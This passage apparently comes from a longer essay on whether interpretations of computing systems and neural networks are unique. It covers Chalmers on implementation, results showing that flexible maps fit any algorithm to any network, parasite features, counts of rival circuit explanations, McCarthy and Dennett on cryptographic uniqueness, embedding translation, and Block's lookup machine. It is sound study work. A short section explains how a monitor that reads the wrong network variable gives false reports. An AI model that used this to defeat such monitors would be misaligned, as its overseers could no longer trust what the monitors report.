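The counter with two relays shows what this adds. It counts 00, 01, 10, 11, where 1 means a closed relay. At each step the second relay switches, and the first switches only if the second was closed. Suppose we try to fake this by replacing the relays with two recorders that each count steps independently. After one step both recorders read "one", and we translate this as 01. Now we reset the second recorder to "none", which should put the system in state 00. The next step should lead to 01, with the first relay still open. But the first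 recorder moves on to "two" because nothing connects it to the second, and we have to translate "two" as a closed relay.

Chalmers found one fake that meets his definition, in which every part records the complete previous state of all the parts. A system with three parts triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No physical system could grow like this for long. Chalmers still thought that his definition should exclude this fake, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each rule, but he did not work out how.

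By this standard, Searle's wall almost certainly does not run WordStar, because its molecules do not depend on one another in the right way. Chalmers agreed that most systems implement several automata and that an observer chooses which one to mention, but he held that each description is objectively true or false. This answers Searle on whether computation is a matter of fact, but it does not resolve harder cases such as Shagrir's device, where several accurate descriptions are rival explanations of the same behaviour.

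Chalmers worried that requiring a separate region for each part might be too strict. Ordinary computers move a variable's value to wherever there is free memory, so the value has no fixed region. But if any property of the whole system could count as a "part", the requirement would no longer rule out fake implementations. He left open how far to relax it. The question is especially important for neural networks, because they often spread one variable over many neurons and use the same neurons for other variables.

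### Any algorithm in any network

When they look for an algorithm in a network, Geiger, Harding and Icard allow a reversible recoding of the activations before grouping them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and three co-authors proved that if any reversible recoding is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it, and passes every interchange intervention. They made five assumptions:

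- **Countable inputs:** someone could in principle list all the possible inputs, as is true of finite texts.
- **No lost information:** different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- **Reachable outputs:** in every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- **Enough room:** the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.
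- **Success:** the network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption is almost certain to hold for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third may fail in theory for some language models, although in practice they seem able to produce every output.

A tiny network that computes XOR shows why the theorem holds. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm stores the first input as a variable V, then outputs 1 if V differs from the second input. Another uses a variable W, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 and W is 0.

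To find V in a hidden layer, we recode the activations for each input as a pair, with one half for V and the other for everything else, and mark both halves with the input they came from. An interchange intervention joins the V half from one input to the other half from another. With four inputs, there are 16 possible pairs. In four of them, both halves come from the same input, so the intervention changes nothing and the network answers correctly. The other 12 pairs match no real input, so we can choose which activations they turn into when we reverse the recoding. We choose activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts.

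| Variable from | Everything else from | Answer predicted with V | Answer predicted with W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

To find W instead, we make different choices for the same pairs. We never run out of unused activations, because a continuous activation space has more points than any list of inputs can use.

Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. Putnam's rock failed Chalmers's test because its map covered only what actually happened. This map gives the right answer for every swap, but only because its builder worked out the 12 answers and wrote them into it, much as Putnam's interpreter has to work out the machine's next state and assign it to the rock. The parts it identifies are also not separate regions of the network, so Chalmers's original definition would reject it.

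### Untrained models that pass the test

The theorem only shows that such maps exist, so the team trained some. In the task with two pairs of objects, they compared maps that picked out single neurons, maps that rotated the activation space, and maps that were reversible neural networks. Rotations found the equality variables well in the first layers but much less well in the third. The more flexible neural-network maps found them almost perfectly in every layer, so a researcher's conclusion about where the network computes equality depends on the map. On an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible map still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%.

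A third algorithm, which copies the first object and then does everything else in one step, stayed near 50% with every type of map. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the team's difficulties as a sign that the maps are very hard to find. That fits the third algorithm, for which the team suspected that the reversible network it used was too small, but maps for the two equality algorithms were easy to find.

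The team then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's single variable recorded whether the two names came in the same order the second time. A flexible map reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before training. It also did well on the two smallest models after training, although those models never learned the task.

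The largest model began to get the sentences right only after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map fitted it almost perfectly from the start, while a rotation came close to a perfect fit only at the end of training and followed the model's progress much more closely. The team tested the flexible maps on new sentences, so the maps had not simply memorised sentences. But accuracy was low when the new sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. The map had apparently learned something about the names in its training data, but a variable for word order should not depend on particular names.

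### Restricting the maps

One remedy, suggested by the results for rotations, is to allow only linear maps. Each layer of a network begins by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding them up, so later layers can easily use information stored along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable in a large pretrained language model that requires a non-linear map. But they describe small networks, trained by Róbert Csordás and colleagues to repeat sequences, that stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a length along that direction. Allowing only linear maps would miss such a system. The researchers who proved the theorem leaned towards linear maps but could not justify the preference formally. They also noticed that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps had learned part of the task.

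Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a normal English language model. The neuron records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A separate direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

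Suppose the neuron is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Both sentences are singular, so their activations are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). A researcher uses a map that computes the sum of the two numbers, and changes the sum in the man's sentence from −3 to the woman's value of 1. The map does this by raising both numbers by 2. The activations become (0, 1), and the model writes "are" instead of "is". The experiment seems to show that gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural, although the model contains no such connection.

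In this example, checking the model's ordinary behaviour would expose the mistake, because without intervention it writes "is" after both subjects. This check fails if the false algorithm also gives the right answers without intervention. Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in two practical tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

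Another remedy is to penalise complicated maps. The map for XOR needed 12 invented entries, and a similar table for 1,000 sentences would need 999,000. A rule about the order of names, however, stays the same length regardless of the number of sentences. A penalty for complexity would therefore exclude very large tables, but it is hard to decide how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. They proposed several ways to trade accuracy against complexity but never agreed on one.

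Geiger, Harding and Icard put more weight on generalisation. They accept that every network implements every suitable algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map would let someone control the network's outputs in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such algorithm explains much, since we seldom want to explain only the behaviour we have already seen. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If we think she uses the three XNOR gates, we expect her to be able to compare pairs of arrows too. If she can't, her internal state represented at best sameness of faces, not sameness in general.

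Jing Huang and colleagues tested this idea on language models. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and the researchers changed details such as the currency, from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Variables they had located with linear maps helped predict whether the model would answer the new versions correctly, including in cases where other prediction methods could fail.

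Generalisation is the best of these tests because the map must fit more than the data used to produce it. It would have ruled out the map that failed on new names, but not the gender neuron. That neuron also responds to "the aunt" and "the uncle", and the verb direction works with any noun, so the false variable would pass on new sentences too. Geiger, Harding and Icard also want the vehicles to be native to the way the system works, which would exclude a neuron with no outgoing connections. It is harder to say what counts as native in a real network, where a direction may have many small effects.

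### Counting the explanations of a small network

The theorem relies on strange maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether sensible methods would leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate. The main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computed XOR perfectly.

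They followed the two procedures that researchers commonly use. The first is to find a part of the network that does the computation and then interpret it. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. Then they looked for logic gates that matched the activity of each neuron. Like Shagrir's device, a neuron with low, medium and high activations can be read as either an OR gate or an AND gate. This ambiguity multiplies from layer to layer, because the interpretation of one neuron limits but does not determine the interpretation of the next. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

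The other procedure starts with an algorithm and searches for it in the network. The team counted 56 formulas for XOR, built from AND, OR and NOT, that a network of this depth could compute. They tried two of them on the example network and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with each algorithm fitting in several places. These mappings assigned variables to groups of neurons and used no elaborate recoding.

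The team deliberately left exchanges of 0 and 1 out of all these totals. They also left out interpretations in which several neurons together form one gate, so the true number for the circuits is higher.

As the number of neurons in each hidden layer increased from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

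Training a network on more tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. The team trained networks with three neurons in each hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as the tasks increased from one to four, but did not change significantly after that. This is probably because a network with several tasks has fewer idle neurons, so there are fewer ways to leave a component out or give it a second role. Adding noise to the inputs, a stricter form of training, reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations, and made no significant difference to the mappings.

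Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only its last layers, which had three neurons each. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation. Each can be joined to any circuit that works in the earlier layers, so if at least one such circuit exists, the whole network has at least 3,209. The task is still very simple for a network, and most of the neurons were in the earlier layers, which were not searched.

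### Whether the explanations conflict

Two explanations can differ without conflicting, as when one describes a computer's program and the other its logic gates. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by holding the behaviour and the method of simplification constant. They called two explanations incompatible if they proposed different algorithms, or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the system.

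The second condition seems too strict, because a network may compute the same thing in two places. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X, which is 0 or 1, is copied to two neurons, A and B, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either neuron reproduces the behaviour when the other is switched off, so choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie. If X is 1 and we force A to 0, however, the whole network still outputs 1 because of B, whereas the circuit that contains only A outputs 0. Forcing B to 0 rules out the circuit with only B in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both neurons. Each neuron is enough to produce the behaviour, but it would be a mistake to call either one alone the mechanism.

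Some of the 85 XOR circuits may be backups of this kind. Interpretations that assign different gates to the same neuron are harder to reconcile. Someone who agrees with Coelho Mollo about Shagrir's device could say that a neuron with three levels of activity has a three-valued function, and that AND and OR are two rough descriptions of it. Many of the 45,543 interpretations would then be compatible, but they would be weaker claims than researchers usually intend. A researcher who labels a neuron "AND" generally means that the network uses it as an AND gate and not equally as an OR gate.

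Similar disagreements exist about circuits in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several circuits that share few connections but all reproduce the model's behaviour. The proof relies on the number of possible combinations of connections. Suppose 40 connections each add between 0 and 5 points to the score of the right answer. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 of them, and the points from each choice total between 0 and 100. If we divide that range into 100,000 equal slices, at least one slice must contain over a million choices with almost the same total. When the right answer leads by a clear margin, small differences in the total do not change which answer scores highest.

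Circuits with different connections may still compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing "D" after "A B C D" and a later "A B C". The team used common words for some extractions and rare words for others. Although the circuits looked specialised for each, connections found with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal states between common and rare words also worked.

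To check that its tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. It confirmed that the rules used different components and found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. So the result for repeated sequences is fairly convincing, at least for whole components. The team did not examine features inside a component.

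*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. This is compatible with the result from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who changed the words but kept the same method of analysis. Together, the findings suggest that circuits found by one method may be variants of a single mechanism, while circuits found by different methods may support conflicting accounts of the mechanism.

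The size of a circuit's components also affects how stable and task-specific the circuit is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were much the same across inputs, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also between inputs for the same task.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) applied complete enumeration to pretrained language models by limiting the search to small groups of neurons. For each natural-language question, it tested every subset of the group of neurons that a researcher would normally report. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is more encouraging than the results for XOR, but the search began with a group that another method had already chosen, so it could not find alternatives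 elsewhere in the model.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation of a network must be unique. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. An explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it lets people predict and control the outputs.

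Researchers disputed this point in 2023 and 2024. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that a method for locating variables could work by activating a "dormant" pathway, which plays no part in the network's normal operation. They called the result an illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the explanation still predicted and controlled what the network did. Méloux and colleagues think the disagreement disappears once each side states what it wants from an explanation. Part of Wu's reply doesn't apply to Sutter and colleagues' example, because the model normally uses the verb direction there, and the false claim is that gender controls it.

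Simplicity is not enough for those who want a single explanation. In the XOR experiments, preferring the circuit with the fewest parts still left ties, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should make a different explanation false. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Forcing A and B to 0 in the two-neuron example is such a test, and it left one answer. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that, in general, more than one map can connect the same lower-level model to the same higher-level one.

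Whether this matters depends on what someone does with the explanation. Someone who wants to change a model's answers can use any map that reliably does so. But a monitor that watches one variable has to read it from the place the network actually uses. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that perfect agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is. If a monitor reads the idle gender neuron, it will report a "plural" signal whenever a woman is mentioned, even though the model still writes "is".

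## Whether rich evidence leaves only one interpretation

Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for networks that computed XOR, but these networks have only four possible inputs, so an explanation has little to account for. The number of explanations fell when they trained networks on more tasks. McCarthy expected the ambiguity to disappear almost completely in systems of practical interest, for the same reason that a long coded message has only one solution.

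### A test for ascribed beliefs

Anyone can write a belief predicate B(*s*, *p*) for a single thermostat, but in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* McCarthy thought it impossible to write one that would work for every machine. He proposed a second-order definition instead, which is a test that such predicates can pass or fail:

β(W, M, B)

This is true when B is a good account of what machine M believes in world W. "Good" means that the beliefs are the ones we would expect the machine to have, whether or not they are true. McCarthy gave several criteria:

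- The beliefs include obvious consequences of other beliefs.
- New beliefs follow from old ones or come from observations or messages, and the beliefs do not change too quickly.
- The beliefs are as consistent as possible.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- The machine believes what it says, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.
- The account ascribes no more beliefs than it needs to explain what the machine does, so stones have none.

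McCarthy recognised that several accounts of a machine might meet these criteria, or none. If several are reasonably good, he counted the machine as believing only what all of them ascribe to it. The readings of the thermostat about the room, the strip and the furnace ascribe no belief in common, so if all three are reasonably good, the thermostat believes nothing by this rule.

McCarthy expected two good but different accounts of a machine's beliefs to be as rare as two different solutions to a cryptogram. People who solve a cryptogram guess the kind of cipher and the meaning of parts of the text, and they stop when they have a sensible message. They never prove that their solution is the only one, but a different solution almost never turns up unless the text is very short. McCarthy also argued that if radically different accounts were common, we would notice ambiguities about our own acquaintances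 that we couldn't resolve. This second argument is weaker, because people who share assumptions about what others want will agree with one another even if other accounts fit equally well.

In a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, McCarthy (1986) wrote that philosophers' examples of machines with two interpretations were misleading, because such cases are rare and arise only when the problem has some symmetry. In other examples, he wrote, only a minor detail remains open. He thought the chance that a chemistry book could also be read as a novel in another language was about the same as the chance that a philosopher would die because all the air had rushed away from his nose. He added the condition that the key to the code must be much shorter than the information in the message.

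### How quickly false solutions disappear

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how long an encrypted message has to be before only one decryption is likely to make sense. *An Extension of the Shannon Theory Approach to Cryptography* (Hellman, 1977) gives a simplified version of the calculation.

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet always stands for the same other letter. The key is the list of substitutions, and there are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Specifying one of them takes H = log₂(26!) = 88.4 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

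There are 26ⁿ strings of *n* letters, which is about 2 to the power 4.7*n*, but only about 2 to the power 1.5*n* of them make sense in English. The difference, D = 4.7 − 1.5 = 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of the language. A wrong key usually turns the cryptogram into what looks like random letters, and the chance that these happen to make sense is 2^(−nD). Multiplying this by the number of wrong keys gives

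expected false solutions ≈ 2^(H − nD)

| Letters in the message | H − nD | Expected false solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.4 | 95 quadrillion |
| 20 | 24.4 | 22 million |
| 28 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| 40 | −39.6 | about one in a trillion |

Ambiguity ends at about 28 letters (88.4/3.2), a length that Shannon named the unicity distance. Hellman compares this with a report by the cryptologist William Friedman that codebreakers could readily solve practically every such message of 25 letters or more.

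The table gives the number of keys, not the number of messages. Only about 33,000 strings of ten letters make sense, so many of the 95 quadrillion keys must give the same message. Keys that give the same message differ only in letters that the message does not contain.

The formula also assumes that a wrong key produces random text, but a key with a single mistake does not. A puzzle in McCarthy's letter shows this. He gave Dennett one solution of a cryptogram, "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" (the prisoner is dead, he said nothing), and asked for another that makes equal sense. One answer is to read "fort" (strong) for "mort". The letter M occurs only once in the sentence and F does not occur at all, so the new key is just as consistent. The two solutions agree on 29 of the message's 30 letters.

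Hellman proved that every cipher of this general type has, on average, at least roughly as many false keys as the formula gives. The formula therefore describes the best case for the codebreaker, and some ciphers leave far more ambiguity.

### Dennett's thermostat and crossword

Dennett reached a similar conclusion by starting with a thermostat, whose mechanism could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different devices. He then imagined giving it an eye to see whether people are shivering, an ear to hear them say that they are cold, and enough geographical knowledge to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. The improved thermostat also chooses its fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

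Each addition leaves fewer environments in which the whole device would work. Nobody could now use it to control a train without rebuilding it. Dennett held that such additions eventually leave only one interpretation in practice, though others always remain possible in principle.

The eye also helps with the old question of whether the thermostat represents the room or its own strip. The improved device might go into the same state when its strip is cold and when its strip is warm but it sees people shivering. The strip's temperature can't explain the second case, but the room's temperature can explain both.

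Dennett later stated the general idea as the "cryptographer's maxim", that anyone who finds one solution to a puzzle has found the only one, except in special circumstances (quoted in *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett*, 2013). His illustration is a crossword with two solutions. If a four-by-four grid has eight clues, each with one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to get every answer wrong. For one of them to fit, the across and down answers must agree in all 16 squares, and two random letters of English match about one time in 15. The expected number of completely different solutions is therefore 65,536/15¹⁶, or about one in 100 trillion. Someone can still make a crossword with two solutions, but only by planning it.

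An interpretation of a person has to satisfy far more constraints than a crossword solution does, because people's bodies and histories tie them to the world in so many ways. Dennett therefore considered Quine's indeterminacy of translation negligible in practice. But he held that if two interpretations did pass every test, no deeper fact, such as "real meanings" in the brain, would make one of them right.

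### Translating without a dictionary

A cipher is a simple case, because each symbol stands for one letter and the message is in a known language. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. They asked whether a computer could translate sperm whale communication into English without any translated examples. They defined a correct translation as the one a mermaid fluent in both languages would give. The computer considers many possible translators and chooses the one whose output is most plausible as English. A language model can judge this because it has learned facts as well as grammar. One model rated "The calf nursed from its mother" as more than 1,000 times more likely than the same sentence with "father" in place of "mother".

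Their example of the method uses three Welsh sentences and four English ones:

| Welsh | English |
|---|---|
| bwytaodd siarc siarc | sharks eat salmon |
| bwytaodd eog bennog | salmon eat herring |
| bwytaodd siarc eog | sharks eat sharks |
| | herring eat mysidacea |

"Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, as "eat" does in every English one. Only "siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, so it must mean "shark". "Eog" then means "salmon", because sharks eat it, and "bennog" means "herring".

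If we remove the Welsh sentence about sharks eating sharks, a second translation also fits, in which "siarc" means "salmon", "eog" means "herring" and "bennog" means "mysidacea" (small crustaceans). This translation differs from the first on all three animals. Restoring the removed sentence removes the ambiguity, but repeating the other two sentences a thousand times would not.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a general result for artificial languages of this kind. With high probability, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most on the order of

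log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Here *n* is the number of things that the target language can name, *r* is the number that the source language can name, and *d* is the average number of relations per thing. The number α measures how far the two languages agree about those relations, and *m* is the number of sentences available. More sentences shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged. The first term shrinks only if there are more relations or more agreement, so richer languages are easier to translate. If α halves, *d* must quadruple to compensate.

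Their other model assumes nothing about the structure of the source language. It relies on the two languages ruling out some of the same nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The error is then on the order of

log |Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|))

where |Θ| is the number of possible translators, |T| is the number of texts in the source language, and α is now the share of texts that both languages exclude. The logarithm of |Θ| measures how long a description of a translator has to be, much as H measures the length of a cipher's key. Translation works when this description is short and the language is large. The team confirmed both results on small invented languages, which are much simpler than anything a whale or a person would use.

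### Matching the vectors of two models

Jha, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on real neural networks in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Different models usually arrange their vectors in incompatible ways. They wanted to translate one model's vectors into another's without knowing which vectors came from the same text.

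Their method, vec2vec, was trained on a million vectors from each model, with no texts in common between the two sets. It searched for a translation that met three main requirements. The translated vectors had to resemble the second model's own, translating a vector there and back had to return roughly the original, and similar vectors had to remain similar.

The team then translated vectors for new texts and compared them with the second model's vectors, in batches of 8,192. Guessing would be right about once in 8,192 attempts. For pairs of text models built on different base networks, the translated vector was closest to the correct one 82% to 100% of the time. The arrangement of the vectors was therefore enough to identify the correct translation almost completely.

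The method was much less accurate on unfamiliar material. It had trained on questions and answers from Wikipedia, and on medical records its accuracy for the same pairs was between 1% and 60%. Its accuracy was at most 35% when translating into the vectors of CLIP, a model trained partly on images, and at most 72% when translating out of them. For some pairs, accuracy was close to zero.

Jha and colleagues also varied the number of vectors from the first model. For one pair of models, accuracy was 1% with 10,000 vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million. This jump resembles the sudden end of ambiguity that Shannon predicted, but the low accuracy with few vectors may show only that the search is difficult, not that another translation would have fitted the vectors equally well. Training was unstable enough that the team kept the best of several runs, and leaving out a single part of the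 method could reduce accuracy to zero.

Another method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same task. A linear map between two spaces of 768 dimensions has about 590,000 entries, while a million vectors contain 768 million numbers. The map, which serves as the key, is therefore very short compared with the evidence, as McCarthy required.

With some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues could also recover some of the content of up to 80% of emails from the translated vectors. But they could run the second model on any text they liked, so they already knew how its vectors related to language. They also assumed that the unknown vectors came from text in a known language. The experiment shows that structure can be enough to match an unknown code to a known one, but not that structure could have given either code its meaning.

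### Keys as long as the message

The argument from cryptography fails if the key can grow with the message. Suppose that a cipher uses a fresh random substitution for every letter. The key for *n* letters is then 4.7*n* bits long, and the number of false solutions is about

2^(4.7n − 3.2n) = 2^(1.5n)

which is the number of all the messages of that length that make sense. A cryptogram of 40 letters has about 10¹⁸ solutions, and a longer one has even more. The flexible maps between networks and algorithms had the same fault, because they could include a separate entry for every intervention.

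McCarthy used this point against Searle, whose Chinese room thought experiment describes a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Searle said the man could also interpret the text as a report of a chess game or a prediction about the stock market. In a letter to *Scientific American*, McCarthy (1990) replied that this is false for texts of any substantial length, because the same words keep recurring in different relations to other words. He challenged anyone to turn a page of conversation from a Chinese novel into a stock-market prediction by changing what the written characters mean. He granted that a computer program could give a text any interpretation, but said the program would probably have to be as long as the text.

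This is a good reply to Searle's example. It also means that the argument depends on the interpreter imposing a limit, such as McCarthy's preference for economical accounts, because a long list of special rules always fits.

### Knowing what a sensible message looks like

A codebreaker can recognise the right solution because it is in English and the wrong ones are gibberish. If someone removed all the redundancy from a message before encoding it (D = 0), no amount of encoded text would be enough to identify the right solution.

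McCarthy's criteria, such as consistency and rational action, likewise narrow the possible interpretations of a system's beliefs. Goldwasser and colleagues use a language model to estimate how plausible a translation is. They imagine a translator that always puts "ocean basin" where a whale means "reef". It would eventually produce a sentence about many sea turtles in the deep ocean, to which the language model would assign a low probability. But if whales knew something true that contradicted everything people had written, the same method would count it against the correct translation. In their proofs, they therefore assume that the language model never assigns a correct translation zero probability. They also mention that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

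Some machines may represent things for which people have no words. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a town where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and finds a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name, or it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence". A system that makes maps could go further and combine spatial, temporal and political relations in a way that no human map does.

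Cappelen and Dever say that Quine's and Davidson's methods might fail to translate such contents because we have no category that sorts things as the machine does, or because the machine lacks the beliefs and desires that those methods are meant to identify. They suggest that we could find a human content that can do a similar job, as "I am in pain" can report what "ouch" expresses. Alternatively, we could adopt the machine's category and let the machine's use of it determine what our new word means. They argue only that alien contents are possible, so the example does not show how common such contents are.

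The chance that some substitution will turn 40 random letters into meaningful English is about one in a trillion. By the same reasoning, an interpreter who looks for familiar contents in a system that has only alien ones should usually find no good interpretation, rather than a false one, but only if the interpreter has strict standards. Accepting a loose fit is in effect using a smaller D. If D fell from 3.2 bits to 0.5, the codebreaker would need about 177 letters instead of 28.

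### Symmetries

Hellman describes an artificial language in which a substitution cipher can never be broken. The writer chooses letters at random, with all 26 equally likely, and repeats each one three times, as in FFFXXXLLL. The redundancy is two-thirds of 4.7 bits, or about 3.1 bits per letter, almost the same as in English, so the formula predicts that ambiguity will end at about 28 letters. But every substitution turns a sentence of this language into another equally likely one, so all 4 × 10²⁶ keys fit however long the text is.

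A cipher that shuffled the order of the letters would break up the triples, so the formula would be a good guide. Even a large amount of redundancy helps identify the key only if decrypting with a wrong key destroys that redundancy.

The same thing can happen outside language. Suppose a machine stores only the distances between towns. A map that fits all the distances has a mirror image that fits them equally well. Adding the distances to another thousand towns would not show which map is correct, but observing that one road turns left would, because it is a different kind of evidence.

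McCarthy was right that lasting ambiguity can come from symmetry, but he may have underestimated how often symmetries occur. Putnam's exchange of cats and dogs is a symmetry of any language if the only evidence is which sentences are true. In notes on Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*, McCarthy (1990) answered Putnam by appealing to the mathematics of short descriptions, and thought it extremely improbable that a complex set of beliefs would have another predictive interpretation. This argument works against most exchanges, because specifying an arbitrary one for 1,000 objects takes about 8,500 bits, but it doesn't work against a symmetry that takes only a few words to describe.

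Two such symmetries came up earlier. Exchanging "true" and "false" along with the sentences only changes the notation, but reversing a person's desires and reasoning, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, gives the opposite account of what the person wants.

### Gross errors and errors of detail

A gross misinterpretation fits the evidence but is wrong about most of what a system represents. Shannon's calculation can be extended to show when this becomes too unlikely to worry about. Suppose that specifying any interpretation we are willing to consider takes at most K bits. Suppose also that each new observation, independent of the others, has a chance of at most 2^(−D) of agreeing with any given interpretation that is grossly wrong. After *n* observations,

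expected number of gross misinterpretations that still fit ≤ 2^(K − nD)

up to a factor of two, because some descriptions may be shorter than K bits. Gross misinterpretation is negligible when nD is well above K. A margin of 20 bits reduces the expected number to about two in a million.

For example, a dictionary that assigned each of a million internal states one of a million possible contents would take about 20 million bits to specify. If each observation had an even chance of exposing any grossly wrong dictionary, a little over 20 million independent observations would be enough. Near-copies of one observation would not count separately.

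There are three ways in which this reasoning can fail:

- K may grow as fast as the evidence, as it does when an interpreter adds a new rule for each awkward case.
- The right interpretation may be missing from the candidates, perhaps because the contents are alien. An interpreter who insists on a close fit will then probably find nothing, but one who simply takes the best available candidate may choose a grossly wrong one.
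- A grossly wrong interpretation may be related to the right one by a symmetry. It then agrees with every observation of the kind we are collecting, so D is zero for that interpretation and only another kind of evidence can exclude it.

Errors of detail are much harder to eliminate. In the dictionary example, a state active in one out of ten million observations would appear only about twice in 20 million, so a mistake about it could easily remain even if the rest of the dictionary were right.

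Some details of an interpretation may have no right answer yet. In his notes, McCarthy discusses Dennett's example of people who use the word "glug" for the gas that burns in their swamps, which is always methane. Dennett held that no fact determines whether "glug" also covers acetylene, another gas that burns. McCarthy thought the speakers need to draw the distinction only when it becomes relevant to their lives, for example when they buy cooking stoves.

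The number of mistakes in an interpretation also doesn't measure how much they matter. An interpreter might identify every word of a message correctly but not know their order, and so couldn't tell whether a dog bit a man or a man bit a dog. In McCarthy's French cryptogram, one wrong letter out of 30 changes the description of a prisoner from dead to strong.

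## What a record of passed tests leaves open

The bound on gross misinterpretation relies on each new observation having some chance of exposing a wrong interpretation. Much of what people know about present AI systems comes from tests the systems have passed, and more tests of the same kind may be unable to expose a wrong interpretation. Moore's rival machine, which behaves correctly until just after the last recorded button press, shows that in theory any record of passed tests is compatible with later failure. Real systems can pass every test and fail later in less contrived ways.

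### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour using only a list. The list contains every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Sloman discussed a similar giant table in 1985.

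Block imagined a machine that cannot fail a test of an hour or less, because its programmers have already written a sensible reply to anything the tester might type. He nevertheless thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's moves show the grandmasters' skill, just as the machine's replies show its programmers' intelligence. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it.

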